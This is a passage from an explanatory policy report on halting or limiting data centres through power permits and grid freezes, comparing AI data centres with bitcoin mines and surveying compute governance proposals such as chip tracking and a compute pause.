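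New York's Executive Order 62 closes part of this gap by counting buildings on adjoining sites as one.

### Generating power on site

A company that cannot get a grid connection can build its own power supply. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates when this is worth the cost in the United States. It models a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which needs about 131 megawatts, and compares four ways of powering it.

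Grid electricity is generally cheaper than power generated on site. In West Texas, solar panels and batteries that serve the site on direct current, which avoids some conversion losses, would supply power at 27 cents a kilowatt-hour, compared with 5.5 cents from Houston's grid. But Newkirk and colleagues also counted the income lost while waiting for power. They valued an hour of one chip at the market rent of $2.40, so a year's delay would cost this data centre about $2.1 billion. They assumed that a solar site takes two years to build, a gas plant about four because of the wait for turbines, and a grid connection two and a half to five, depending on the state.

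With the cost of waiting included, solar panels and batteries were the cheapest option in 85% of American locations. If a gas plant could open in three years, the figure fell to about 55%. The result held in upstate New York, which has some of the country's weakest sunshine, because the wait for a grid connection there is long. The waiting times come from data on new power stations rather than new customers, so they are only a rough guide. A government freeze on connections would lengthen the wait and strengthen the case for leaving the grid.

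The same figures show how differently AI companies and miners respond to a halt:

| Per megawatt-hour | AI data centre | Bitcoin mine |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $1,830 | About $64 |
| Cost of off-grid solar power in West Texas | $270 | $270 |

The AI figure divides the chips' hourly rent by 131 megawatts. The mining figure uses the July 2026 revenue in VanEck's *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026), $30.60 a day for each thousand trillion guesses per second, and assumes machines that use 20 joules per trillion guesses. Neither figure subtracts the cost of the machines, which is much higher for AI. Off-grid power would cost the AI company about 15% of its revenue and the miner four times its revenue. A freeze on grid connections can therefore stop a miner from building when an AI company in the same position would go ahead with off-grid power.

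On-site power still needs land and often permits. Newkirk and colleagues assume that solar panels take up 4.17 acres per megawatt. If panels average a quarter of their peak output, the 131-megawatt site would need more than 2,000 acres of them, and more to cover long cloudy spells. A local authority could refuse a solar project that large. In New York, it might also need wetland or stormwater approvals, which Davis Wright Tremaine lists among those the governor's order may put on hold. A gas plant would need an air permit from DEC, as the state's gas-fired mines did.

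On-site generation can also replace one local harm with another. Elon Musk's company xAI used turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Brookings reports that residents, who already faced a high risk of cancer, feared dirtier air. A community group began monitoring the pollution itself, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company.

### From mining machines to AI chips

Grandfathering lets existing mines keep their power, and most of the rules don't require owners to keep using it for mining. A mine's power connection may now be worth more than the mine. Ansari (2026), in research for S&P Global, names Riot Platforms, Core Scientific, Hive and TeraWulf among the listed miners that are moving capacity to AI and similar work, and VanEck reports that TeraWulf has a lease with the AI company Anthropic. In Québec, where new miners have had no access to power since 2023,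 the former Bitfarms won local approval in Sherbrooke in July 2026 for a 96-megawatt AI data centre, according to a TheEnergyMag headline. At the ratio Newkirk and colleagues use, 96 megawatts would run about 73,000 H100 chips. Greenidge's site at Dresden is also moving toward AI computing.

Conversion has been slower than such announcements suggest. In the latest Cambridge survey, only about 10% of miners had switched some of their power to AI, and more than 40% of the rest said they were definitely looking into it. Most named cost as the main obstacle. AI servers need better cooling and networks than mining machines, and a site with plenty of electricity may lack fibre or water.

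The survey covers companies with a little more than half of the network's hash rate, and those that answered may differ from the rest. Even so, a government that halts new mines to save electricity should not expect existing mines to free up power when mining becomes unprofitable.

### Computing inside an approved building

Permits and connection agreements control what a company may build and how much electricity it may draw. They rarely control what its computers calculate; exceptions include the special rates for miners in Québec and in Grant County, Washington. A company that runs an approved data centre for online shops can start training an AI model there without asking anybody, as long as it has the chips.

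Power thresholds leave a serious gap for anyone who hopes to limit AI through electricity, because some frontier training runs could fall below them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI. At 131 megawatts per 100,000 chips, that would require 13 to 131 megawatts. The low end is below the thresholds in New York's order (50 megawatts) and the legislature's unsigned act (20 megawatts). A developer can also spread one training run over several smaller sites, a method that AI companies are still improving.

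A trained model can run on a few chips. A standard server with eight of them draws about 7 kilowatts, roughly as much as three electric kettles. A halt on large sites could not stop people from running a dangerous model that somebody had already released.

Better algorithms let a fixed supply of computing do more. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even the lowest estimate far exceeds the 40% yearly improvement from chips.

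### What compute governance writers say about electricity

Compute governance is the study of how governments could control AI through the hardware it needs, and its main proposals concern chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 non-emergency measures that could support a halt, such as tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and limiting the computing used for a training run. Refusing permits or power to new buildings is not among them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would block training runs above a set amount of computation wherever they took place.

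These writers prefer restricting chips to restricting buildings because chips come from few places, while almost any region can supply land and electricity. Barnett and colleagues count dozens of highly advanced factories, and one of their plans is to stop making new AI chips altogether, which rival countries could easily verify. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also describes the narrow supply chain as a major source of leverage, but warns that international restraint could concentrate power.

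Electricity has a smaller part in these plans, mainly as evidence. Inspectors could use a factory's power consumption to confirm that it had shut down, and Barnett suggests studying power infrastructure for signs of hidden data centres. As a last resort, if states could not trust any method of monitoring chips, they could power off the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the harmless uses too.

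A halt with a size threshold may even make AI computing harder to control. Barnett wants AI chips to stay in a small number of large data centres that governments can watch. A rule that stops only sites above 20 or 50 megawatts gives companies a reason to build more, smaller sites.

Permits and power have the advantage that governments already control them, so a freeze on power could begin tomorrow. According to Barnett and colleagues, several of the measures for chips, including hardware that reports its own location, do not yet have a working prototype. There are two ways to estimate what a freeze on power would achieve.

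*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed federal halt, predicts that a one-year freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months. AI companies would use the time to do better research with the computers they had. A simple calculation supports this prediction. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and their electricity use has doubled each year. Skipping one doubling of electricity use would leave them with half the performance they would otherwise have had, which is about nine months' growth at the old rate.

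A lasting freeze would have a much larger effect. With fixed power, computing would grow 1.4-fold a year at best, down from 2.5-fold, which is a little over a third of the old rate in logarithmic terms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that AI progress slows in the same proportion. They measure progress by the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If growth in computing for research slowed that much, each doubling would take about 19 months.

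That estimate assumes that every leading developer in the world obeys the freeze and that computing, rather than the supply of researchers, limits new ideas. If AI systems can do the research themselves, progress could be much faster on the same hardware. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on only two families of AI models and do not consider the evidence decisive.

### The cost to other users

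The Sanders bill would halt data centres above 20 megawatts that use high-powered server racks or liquid cooling, along with any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, objects that ordinary cloud and business data centres have the same features. By its figures, AI was about a quarter of data centre work in 2025, and the rest included banking, shopping and video. Purser describes the bill as "regulating buildings, in order to constrain compute, in order to pause capabilities", and thinks each step loses some of the effect.

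This objection is stronger for AI than for mining. A mine does only one job, so a rule against mines affects only mining. New York's order exempts only a few uses, so it will cover some sites that do little AI work. This hardly matters to a government worried about electricity bills, because a megawatt used by a video service adds as much to the grid's costs as one used by an AI company.

*Plateau That Never Comes* (2026), a paper on the AI industry's environmental claims, proposes addressing both problems by capping a data centre's total electricity use and ranking its workloads by need when power is short. The cap would stop owners from using more electricity as chips became more efficient. Computing could still grow under the cap, as in the table above. Somebody would also have to decide which workloads were necessary, a judgement that Norway's government had called too vague to write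 into law.

### Where the projects go

Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, but building continued elsewhere in the region. Purser notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and expects an American halt to send projects to places with weaker environmental rules. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the AI industry, uses similar evidence in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* to argue for a single nationwide halt. After opposition in Memphis, one developer moved its project across the state line, where it affected the same air and water.

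Neither case shows how much construction a halt prevents. Some of the data centres in Malaysia would probably have been built there without Singapore's pause, since land is cheaper, and nobody has measured relocation for AI as George and colleagues did for mining after China's ban. A halt also affects AI differently from mining. When a mine closes, other miners win the coins it would have won, but when New York refuses a data centre, the chips meant for it are still made and their owner looks for another building. Computing falls only if suitable buildings with power run short everywhere, or if the delay is long enough for the chips to lose much of their value.

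Buildings with power are now harder to find in some obvious places. The Texas moratorium of August 2026 freezes approvals for data centres seeking grid connections, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). It therefore does not cover the off-grid sites in West Texas that Newkirk and colleagues found worthwhile. Brookings counts at least 100 American localities that have approved pauses.

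Rivalry between countries makes a wider halt harder to achieve. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure and should speed up permits and grid connections. Barnett accepts that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, and therefore wants any restraint to be international, with inspections. No government has yet agreed with another to halt data centres, and the mining moratoria were also separate national, provincial or state decisions.
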